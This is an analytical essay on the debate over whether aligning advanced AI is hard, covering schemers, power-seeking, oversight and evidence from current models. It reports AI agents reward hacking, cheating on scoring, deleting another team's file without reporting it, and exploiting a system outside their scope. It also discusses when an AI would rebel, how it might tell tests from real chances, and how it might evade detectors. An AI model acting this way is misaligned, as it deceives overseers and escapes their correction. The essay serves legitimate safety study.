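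Another reason Pope doubts that training produces schemers is that he thinks deep networks favour short circuits, which can fit in more places. In a network of 100 layers, a circuit that needs 50 consecutive layers can start in 51 places, while one that needs all 100 can start in only one. A schemer needs extra steps because it starts from an unrelated goal and then works out that it should please its trainers, so training should first find circuits that do what the trainers want without that reasoning.

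This is a reasonable point about elaborate schemes, but it doesn't apply to the thumbs-up button, since caring about the button takes no more steps than caring about the person. Depth also limits models less than it did in 2023, because they now write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

The argument about plots holds for a superintelligence only if the score still penalises bad aims when nobody can check the work. The gap between work that is good and work that only looks good is also likely to be widest then.

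### Unlimited experiments

Researchers can copy an AI, test a training method on it in a simulated world, then restore the original and test another method. They can repeat this thousands of times, and the AI remembers none of it. Psychologists can't do this with people, so Belrose and Pope infer that research on controlling AI will advance much faster than research on controlling people. They are probably right, but safety depends on how fast control research advances compared with AI's abilities.

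Byrnes objected that the experiments suit models whose weights stay fixed after training. He expects the most powerful AI to learn continually, as brains do, so that even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the AI that researchers tested. Belrose answered that researchers can include continual learning in their tests, and that if such learning is unstable, it should damage an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. Byrnes accepted that one newspaper would rarely matter, but he was thinking of an AI whose values gradually change over years on a job.

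Byrnes also asked Belrose and Pope to disavow the whole essay if the most powerful AI turns out not to resemble language models. Belrose denied that their arguments depend on this resemblance, and said they apply whenever developers optimise an AI's weights directly. Byrnes finds many of the essay's hopes plausible for AI trained like today's models, along with some pessimistic stories about such AI. Much of his disagreement with Belrose and Pope is therefore about what kind of AI developers will build.

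A system able to overpower humanity will at some point have its first real chance to do so, and researchers can't rehearse that situation. They can stage false chances, but Soares expects a capable system to find ways of telling them from the real thing. He also doubts that people's first theory of how artificial minds work will hold up under such new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but turned out to be wrong at very high energies. Physicists had time to replace it, but people who lost control of a superintelligence would not get a second try.

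So Belrose and Pope have to assume that a system will behave the same way when it knows the opportunity is real. People have more reason to accept this if they expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, with real but limited chances to do harm, than if they expect a single leap.

### Simple values, learned early

The fourth argument is about the order in which a network learns:

1. Children pick up their society's values within a few years, so those values can't be very complex.
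2. Networks find simple and common ideas easiest to learn and to use in decisions.
3. AI will therefore acquire human values before it is capable of destroying civilisation.
4. An AI that is already moral will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

Soares replies that Belrose and Pope confuse knowing what people want with caring about it. Everyone agrees that a capable AI will know what people want, but a con artist also knows what his victims want. The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei is a recent example of the difference. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents involved, which observed that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same, and that they should continue.

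Pope said that Soares had again answered the wrong argument. Pope and Belrose had claimed that a network can easily connect human values to its decisions, as well as represent them. This is a better argument, since a machine that consistently bases its decisions on human values cares about them in the way that matters. But it is a prediction about what a network learns first in training, and nobody can check it for abilities that no AI has yet.

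Premise 4 also has a problem. *Some quick thoughts* describes a young model as a messy collection of habits that roughly match what people reward. As training turns the model into a more general planner, it may not keep its earlier values, because planners with many different goals could score equally well. The paper accepts that a moral AI would help prevent this if it were already clever and coherent enough. The argument therefore requires the AI to become good, and able to protect its values, before it becomes a more general planner.

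Belrose and Pope also point out that language models can already judge the morality of complicated actions. But they judge consequences that someone has described to them. If a superintelligence proposed a plan whose effects no person could foresee, a weaker model would probably fail to foresee them too, even if it had good values.

Großmann disputes premise 1. Human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, and AI may itself change the values by which people later judge it. These problems matter less for extinction than for most other questions, because people who disagree about sexuality or free speech still agree that they do not want to die. They matter much more to anyone who wants an AI to run the world on humanity's behalf.

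### Can each generation control the next?

All four arguments are most convincing for AI that people can still check. For AI beyond that point, Belrose and Pope propose using each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next, and they see no reason why this could not "continue indefinitely". Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with them and asked for a concrete account of how it would work.

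The chain has to be very reliable for the total risk to be only 1%. Suppose it takes ten handovers to get from today's models to a superintelligence. Each handover can then have only about a 0.1% chance of failing. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the chain has about a 40% chance of failing. This calculation overstates the risk if a later generation can repair an earlier mistake, and understates it if a misaligned generation hides its mistakes from the people checking it.

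The chain of AIs could go on for a long time if each one truly shares people's aims and instils them in its successor. But if people only monitor each AI closely enough to keep it from doing harm, the chain may break at the first one whose work they can't follow. *Some quick thoughts* notes that pessimists always expected weak systems to manage other weak systems safely, so success with weak systems should not change their minds much.

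### Leike's case for a solvable problem

Researchers at the leading companies have since made a more cautious case. In early 2025, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was nervous because reinforcement learning was producing models that lied and cheated on programming tests, and he wrote an internal memo about it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that the memo aged badly and says he has never been more optimistic.

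He relies mainly on automated audits, in which one AI tempts a model to misbehave and another judges the transcript. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, models from several companies became much better aligned during 2025. He was most encouraged by how little work this took. Some extra examples, training prompts and artificial data reduced one kind of serious misconduct in Anthropic's models almost to zero. He adds that it would be just as easy to train a malicious Claude.

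Leike says this evidence is limited because researchers are still working "on easy mode", where they can read and understand what models do. With a superhuman model, they would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't look at and didn't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says nobody has solved it.

Researchers might try to prove that such a system is aligned instead of judging its work, but Großmann collects mathematical results against a general method for doing so. For networks that can run any computation, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system will meet a given standard of conduct on all inputs. These results concern the worst case, and a proof might still be possible for a particular system and a narrow standard. They weaken Altman's hope of a robust guarantee, but Leike's goal of models that deserve trust is less demanding.

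Other researchers have become more optimistic too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

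Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because he expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expects this because models are expensive, improve slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. This is mostly a claim about how AI will become powerful. If he came to expect a sudden leap in capability, he would lose much of his reason for optimism without learning anything new about alignment.

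Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that simple methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected. He still expects a lot to break down once models far exceed human ability. He thinks the risk depends greatly on effort, and could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and developers invested heavily in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but he says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard people expect of nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation.

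### Character from human text

As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Some of the most impressive systems of the time learned purely by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it what people care about.

Language models instead start by learning from human writing, and the new argument is that this pretraining already gives them many human motives and characters, including decent ones. On this view, developers only have to bring out a good character and strengthen it, which should be much easier than building one from nothing. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately". Anthropic's constitution relies on this understanding, because a model can't follow a written instruction to be harmless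 unless it knows what harm is.

The result can impress even a worried researcher such as Hubinger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he compares what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each want if they knew more and thought longer. He finds the choice between them a close call and would probably pick Claude.

Human writing also contains plenty of ambition, resentment and deceit, so developers still have to bring out the right character in a model. And models now get much more of their training from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards results. A researcher commenting on *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting* argues that this makes every alignment problem harder, because it is difficult to set exactly the right limits on how a model may get its results. After a year of surprises, he thought alignment was at least as hard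 as he had previously believed.

Soares had raised a deeper problem in 2023, which is that human habits of thought can lead to very different conclusions in a mind with different motives. An AI trained to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann might reason, as he would in its place, that it was not human, that strange beings were trying to use it, and that it should work out what it really wanted before helping them.

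The argument from human text therefore holds only if the humanlike character survives training for work that no human has done and is safe in a position that no human has held. Many people would trust a decent neighbour with their house keys but not with permanent and unlimited power over the world.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it. That AI could then figure out how to align a superintelligence. People could still follow its work, because it would be at their level in their own field. He argues that if people are capable of solving the problem, so is this AI, and there could be far more copies of it than there are human researchers.

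The idea predates the models that might carry it out. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. The child might limit the adult's authority, or have the candidates criticise one another and then check only the simple facts itself.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested the plan on a small version of the problem. A weak model has to teach a stronger one, as people would have to teach a superintelligence. The measure of success is how much of the gap between them the student closes:

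performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

Here the best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also worked on math and programming problems. But another top method brought no measurable gain when the team tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The team suspects it implemented the method badly.

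The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and check the score to see whether the change was right. The researchers caught this because they had the correct answers and could inspect what the agents did.

In a later experiment on more realistic problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents worked on small models, with about half an hour of training for each attempt. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents used only one test as their guide, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

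Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one every time. The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had one attempt each and the AI's result was the best of about 150. But the plan relies on cheap labour that can make many attempts, and an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. The team also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs it monitored, and excluded those runs.

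Both experiments had a score to aim at. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. They worry that honest AIs doing this research could convince everyone, themselves included, that a dangerous system is safe. They deliberately set aside the danger that the AIs might sabotage the work.

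Someone eventually has to combine all the evidence into a judgement about whether the next model is safe to use. Suppose people start with even odds that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals, then read ten papers that each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, those odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, they may amount to a single piece of evidence, even if each paper is sound. The odds would then be only 2 to 1, and the chance would still be 33%.

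Human scientists also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some of these may be errors no person would make. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

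Leike partly anticipates this. He admits his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers. He suggests AI researchers could try a great many ideas, keep the ones that work, and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition is a good way to catch lucky results, but it can't reveal a mistaken assumption shared by every experiment.

A more basic objection, from *Some quick thoughts*, is that an AI capable of the hardest thinking in alignment would already be dangerous. A commenter there replied that checking work often takes much less effort than producing it. Wen and colleagues' experience gives this reply some support, since they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But they expect that methods people can't easily verify will eventually appear.

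Even if the plan works, it has to work fast enough, because AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more powerful. Bowkis and colleagues point out that progress in capabilities is generally easier to measure than progress in alignment, and AI is best at automating measurable work. Suppose each field has ten years of work left, and AI does the measurable part a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. If 90% of alignment research and 99% of capabilities research is measurable, alignment will take about 13 months and capabilities about ten weeks. Leike says decisions that depend on taste take up a very small share of his team's time today. Which field finishes first could depend on whether that share stays small as the problems get harder.

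## Arguments that alignment is hard

Most of the hopeful arguments assume that researchers can find their mistakes and fix them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known statement of the pessimists' case, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with superintelligence people won't get the chance. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, they predict that an AI trained with anything like current methods will pursue ends that seem pointless and alien to us, and that human extinction will be a side effect. Their case has roughly four steps:

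1. Almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
2. Training selects an AI for its behaviour, and many different goals produce the same good behaviour.
3. People can't judge the work of a system much more capable than they are, so their feedback fails when they need it most.
4. The first real test of a superintelligence comes when it could kill everyone, and nobody can repair a failure after that.

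### Why an AI might seek power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that, with some caveats, an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Suppose one AI has the goal of proving theorems and another has the goal of growing pumpkins. Both would achieve more with more money and computers, and neither would make progress after being shut down. Both would also resist a change to their goals, because the second AI, for example, would stop growing pumpkins if it were given a different goal.

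But an AI may have a reason to seize power and a better reason not to. Let V_coop be how well its goal fares if it cooperates with people, V_win how well if it takes over, and V_fail how well if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is q, trying is worthwhile when

q × V_win + (1 − q) × V_fail > V_coop

Suppose an AI values a successful rebellion at 100, cooperation at 20 and a failed rebellion at 0. It will rebel once its chance of success passes 20%. If it values cooperation at 95, it will wait until the chance passes 95%. So an AI whose wishes people can satisfy almost completely has little to gain from rebelling. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a jumble of preferences, and a single open-ended one would make more resources useful without limit.

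The formula describes an agent that measures every option against a fixed standard and takes the best one. Trained models may not work like this. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) think a model learns a large set of habits that particular situations trigger, and that people call the result a goal when that is a convenient summary. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a second model to estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system could search an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect it would find ones that exploit flaws in the second model, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than the ruthless plans one might expect, such as blackmailing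 the managers into cancelling all surgery.

They are probably right about that system, but any hospital using it would notice that nobody was getting an operation and pay for one that got better results. Hubinger thinks this commercial pressure is the main danger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he points to the money companies could make from an AI chief executive, which would have to pursue aims in the real world for months or years. He also mentions Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business. Training models on such tasks would directly reward acquiring resources, gaining influence and staying in operation. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would create a coherent agent with long-term goals, whereas a little of it only brings out a character the model had already learned from human text.

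A commenter on Hubinger's post replied that developers have now built very capable AI, and that it "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". On this view, models start out benign and reinforcement learning changes them only slightly, so making them ruthless would take more reinforcement learning than anyone is likely to do. The commenter and Hubinger therefore disagree mainly about how much training on long tasks it takes to turn a well-meaning character into a single-minded one. Although instrumental convergence doesn't describe today's models very well, companies have good reasons to build a kind of system that it does describe.

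### Many goals behind the same behaviour

In another online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI trained to paint your barn red might end up liking red barns, but it might instead like bright colours, smooth arm movements or your approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter AI that could get bright colours or approving looks in other ways.

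Carlsmith has turned this thought into an argument about *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other aim later. It is known as the counting argument:

1. To score well in training without scheming, an AI needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because good behaviour is a means to it.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well.
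4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself prefers a looser version, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. In an experiment they cite, a network was trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers using only 992 of the hundred million possible questions. Each question has 19,999 possible answers, and a function that gets the 992 right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the new sums right, so if training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly get most new sums wrong. Yet such networks do learn to add numbers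 they have never seen.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a network close to these that got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of bad outcomes is no evidence of how likely training is to reach one. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

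*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses an old paradox to illustrate a deeper problem with counting. If you draw a triangle with equal sides and its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle, the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. It is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, a "random" goal has no definite meaning until someone explains how to choose the goal. The post adds that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution regularly produces legs because they are useful.

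Hubinger and Byrnes answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of lists of answers, because a network is more like a program. A simple program can exist in many more versions than a complicated one. In a memory of 1,000 bits, if a program for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so there are 2^900 versions of it. If a table of memorised answers takes 900 bits, there are only 2^100 versions. The programs that add therefore outnumber the memorised tables by a factor of 2^800. Counting programs this way correctly predicts that networks generalise.

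It also means that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones, which doesn't help much if the goal people want is complicated. Byrnes points out in a comment on the essay that "pursue whatever happens to be in this part of the memory" is shorter than a description of helpfulness. An AI with such a goal would still give the right answers in training if it was clever enough to see why it should. He grants that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against scheming. He also agrees that counting gives almost no reason for alarm about systems that aren't yet capable of scheming.

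The comparison with addition also leaves out that researchers can check the network's answers to new sums, because they already know the correct ones. Another commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. The result is encouraging, because a small change to the training was enough to pick out the intended goal. But the researchers had to know what to move, and they could see where the AI went. To do the same for a superintelligence's loyalty, they would need training cases in which it really could take over.

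The counting argument is a reason not to assume that an AI has the goal people wanted, but it can't justify a high probability of a bad goal. That probability depends on which goals training favours, and nobody knows that yet.

### Sugar, contraception and dogs

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about goals with an analogy to natural selection. It favoured people who had more surviving descendants, yet people don't generally care about maximising that number, and they invented contraception. Soares gave another example on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat well, but after people developed the technology to make Oreos, the same taste led them away from healthy food. He expects an AI's helpfulness to fail in the same way, as a small mismatch that hardly matters in training becomes a large one when the AI has more options.

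Critics doubt that evolution is a good model of training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to animal breeding, in which people choose the animals that have the traits they want. People turned wolves into dogs this way, and most dogs are friendly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers the analogy in place of evidence and has no theory that data could refute. Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, complains that the book has examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises it doesn't fully explain.

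Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and training are different, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they explain why they think the differences make friendly AI less likely. The human genome has to produce an entire brain from about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, so it has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that make people actually care about honesty are a compact way of making them seem honest, so evolution sometimes found that solution. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly and can store a vast range of conversational patterns, so it has less need to make an AI care about honesty in order to make it seem honest. They also note that evolution usually doesn't produce anything like human kindness. Male lions, for instance, routinely kill other males' cubs.

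There is some evidence against this guess. If extra room encouraged networks to store a patchwork of special cases, larger networks should be worse at handling new ones, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse. The reply also weakens the original analogy, because the less training resembles evolution, the less anyone can learn about AI from the human taste for sugar. Human evolution is still one clear case in which selection for a result produced minds that want something else. It proves that this can happen, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

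The analogy with breeding is also limited because a breeder can tell whether a dog is tame. Dogs don't fake tameness for years to satisfy breeders, but an AI that understood what its developers were looking for might pretend to have it.

### When people can't judge the work

In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that current alignment methods would therefore not scale to superintelligence. MIRI opens its memo on developers' limited control with this passage. Current methods depend on people noticing bad behaviour. If an AI designs a financial system that no person can understand, graders may approve a dangerous design as readily as a safe one, and training will then reinforce whatever led the AI to produce it.

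Hubinger describes the difficulty as a lack of ground truth. If people can see from a record of a model's actions that something is wrong, researchers can change the training, rerun it and check whether the problem is gone. They can't do this if the fault is too subtle for anyone to see. He thinks people haven't reached this point yet. Some records are now so long that reviewers need an AI's help to get through them, but he says this is only because the models do a lot, and people can still understand the work.

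The optimists' answer, as Belrose and Pope propose, is to have each generation of AI help people supervise the next, a form of what researchers call *scalable oversight*. A person who couldn't find a flaw in a 10,000-line program may still recognise one when an AI points to the line. Even if no handover goes badly, this works only if each assistant adds enough to what people can supervise. Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale, with people at 1. If each assistant lets people supervise a system 20% more capable than the last, they will be able to supervise systems above 10 after 13 rounds. But if the first assistant adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and each later one half as much as the one before, people will never be able to supervise a system at 2. Nobody has such a scale, and the first few successes would look much the same in both cases.

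Supervisors could also look at what happens inside a model. Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned in a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it. A detector that reads the model's internal activity could therefore keep working after the model's behaviour had stopped being informative. The commenter who saw little danger in reinforcement learning would also train models against such detectors. This is risky because the training would reward any change that avoided detection, whether the model stopped having bad thoughts or started having them in a form that the detector misses.

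Hubinger supports handing alignment research to AI, but he doesn't want people to stop working on the hardest parts themselves. If they stopped, they wouldn't know what to ask the AI for and would struggle to judge its work.

### The first real test

Yudkowsky and Soares put the most emphasis on the difference between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. *A Closer Look at Before and After* asks the reader to imagine making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to test him. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and deny him the job, so you would learn little from his good conduct there about what he would do with an army.

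The formula for when an AI would rebel leads to the same conclusion. An AI that would rebel once its chance of success passes 20% behaves perfectly while the chance is 5%, so testing its behavior at 5% can't distinguish it from an AI that would never rebel.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that staging a false chance wouldn't solve this, because an AI that falls for it is weaker than the one that matters, and being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Reading the AI's mind to predict what it would do would require relying on an untested theory of how minds change, because its mind is likely to change a great deal on the way to superintelligence. Having several superintelligences police each other doesn't help either, because that arrangement also has to work the first time. They admit that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, as with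 some space probes, but those engineers understood what they were building.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) thinks the story about Bob leaves out most of what will happen. He expects many generations of Bobs, which will start as interns and work their way up to running a team, then perhaps a town, a province and a whole country. For the pessimists' story to come true, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until people made them dictators of the world, by design or by accident. Barak finds it hard to believe that AIs would hide their intentions without a single slip while they still made mistakes at everything else. He expects increasingly large failures along the way, in the real world if not in the laboratory. If things go badly, he thinks it will be because people had many chances to get it right and missed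 them all.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and the one where "failure kills the observer". People still have to apply lessons from one side of the gap to the other. Another participant accepted this but denied that it shows the risk is high. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To show that alignment will fail under new conditions, pessimists have to explain what is different about them and why that would make the method fail. They answer that an AI has a reason to betray people only when it can succeed. This is a serious answer if the AI is scheming, but it gives no reason to expect an AI that actually shares people's aims to change.

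Barak accepts that once models run much of the world's infrastructure, they could do enormous damage if they all suddenly turned malicious, quite possibly up to human extinction. He and Yudkowsky agree that future AI could be this powerful, but disagree about whether people will have learned to control it well enough to prevent this by then.

### Why today's success may not count for much

Hubinger shares some of Barak's optimism about current models, but thinks they have hardly tested the reasons for expecting alignment to be difficult. At the start of 2024 he gave three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned AI, and put a probability on each:

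- Pretraining alone produces a misaligned agent: 5–10%.
- Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model learned from its training text: 10–15%.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates an agent that seeks power: 20–25%.

By late 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because much larger models had still learned only to predict text. Researchers had encountered the second problem, but in an easy form, because they could detect the bad characters when these wrote down their intentions or fell for staged scenarios. Developers had done too little training on long tasks to learn much about the third problem.

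He expects the bad characters to become harder to catch, both because models will be better liars and because the characters themselves will change. A weak model can imitate a villainous robot from fiction quite well, but is very bad at imitating a real superintelligence. As models improve, reinforcement learning will favour characters based on the model's guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, since those will do better at difficult tasks. Some of these characters may be aligned, but the misaligned ones would have no reason to act like film villains.

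Hubinger therefore wants researchers to create the hard problems on purpose, in models they call *model organisms*. Transformer explains that the name refers to the fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are easy to work with. Researchers build a particular fault into a model, and because they know it is there, they can measure whether a method removes it. Hubinger thinks developers will eventually have to align a system without being able to check the result. Their best evidence for a training method may then be that it worked on model organisms. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a fault built in on purpose may be unlike one that arises by itself in a superintelligence.

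MIRI's memo instead argues from the failures of current AI, which MIRI thinks developers can only patch by trial and error. One example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company wanted a truth-seeking AI, but Musk has admitted that Grok was "too eager to please". He tried changing its written instructions and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. The memo also lists cases of cheating and deception, and of models detecting that they are being tested.

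Hubinger calls most current models pretty well aligned, while MIRI says that developers can barely control them. Both may be right, because a model can behave well most of the time without anyone knowing how to guarantee that it always will. But if pessimists dismiss good behaviour because today's systems are too weak to be informative, they can't treat bad behaviour as proof of what a superintelligence would do. Failures are somewhat stronger evidence, since a method that can't stop a weak model from lying is unlikely to stop a strong one, but developers may find a better method before strong models exist.

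One participant in the discussion of Barak's post would like models to score close to zero on misconduct tests before companies make them more capable. Another warned against giving researchers that target, because falling misconduct rates will look like progress even if the underlying problem remains.

### How much depends on speed

The pessimists' case depends most on the claim that people get only one attempt. Without it, their other arguments imply a lot of trouble, but trouble that people could recover from. Suppose a method of alignment has a 50% chance of failing. If people can detect each failure and try something new with the same odds, the chance of failing five times in a row is only about 3%. If the first failure is final, the chance of failure is 50%. But having only one attempt would be little cause for worry if the method almost always worked, so the pessimists also need their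 arguments about hidden goals and weak supervision to show that failure is likely.

How many rehearsals people get before that attempt depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose each rehearsal halves the chance that a fatal fault remains, provided the lessons carry over to a system that could really take over. If they don't carry over, the chance stays at 50%. These figures are invented, but they show what Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about:

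| Chance that the lessons carry over | Risk after one rehearsal | Risk after six rehearsals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 6% |
| 20% | 45% | 40% |

Barak thinks the lessons from earlier AI systems will probably carry over to more powerful ones, so in his view slow progress would help a lot. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, so he can grant that progress may be gradual and remain almost as worried. In his view, more practice on earlier systems would help very little unless researchers found a theory good enough to make the lessons carry over.

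The two beliefs aren't fully independent. With small steps, the last system that people can safely test will closely resemble the first one that could overpower them, so its good behaviour is better evidence of how the later system will behave. Small steps also make it more likely that a schemer will reveal itself. If an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises slowly from 5% to 95% over many generations, an impatient AI may act at 20%. That attempt would probably fail and alert everyone, but it would succeed one time in five. If the chance jumps from 5% to 95% in a single generation, no AI faces odds in between. A patient AI might also leave the takeover to its successors, but Barak thinks it would have to care about little besides takeover and identify with models that don't exist yet.

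In the book's story, an AI called Sable goes wrong after a single 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a run like that. He expects AI to match a top hacker, then a top team, then a national agency over a long period, while defenders use AI too. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The problem* estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

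Pessimists often point to human history as evidence for a sudden leap in AI abilities, because people went from stone tools to rockets with hardly any change to their brains. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew quickly. Developers already keep what a model learns, so AI can't make a similar leap by starting to retain it. This is a good reply to the historical argument, but it doesn't rule out a leap from another source, such as AI systems that take over AI research.

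More time would help only if researchers spent it on the right problems. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to be working on the technical problems he considers central. He calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level.

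## What the behaviour of current AI models shows

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so both sides look for support in existing models. In 2026, researchers measured how often AI agents cheat, found some of them attacking real people during tests, and partly explained why training produces such behaviour.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, the use of shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the job. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New*). One agent that had to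 free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so models from the same company can differ almost eightfold.

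Optimists can point out that some of the most capable models cheat least. MIRI, however, cites a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, that more capable models schemed more often. Cheating and scheming aren't the same thing, but if misconduct in general simply increased with ability, GPT-6.2 Astra should have cheated often.

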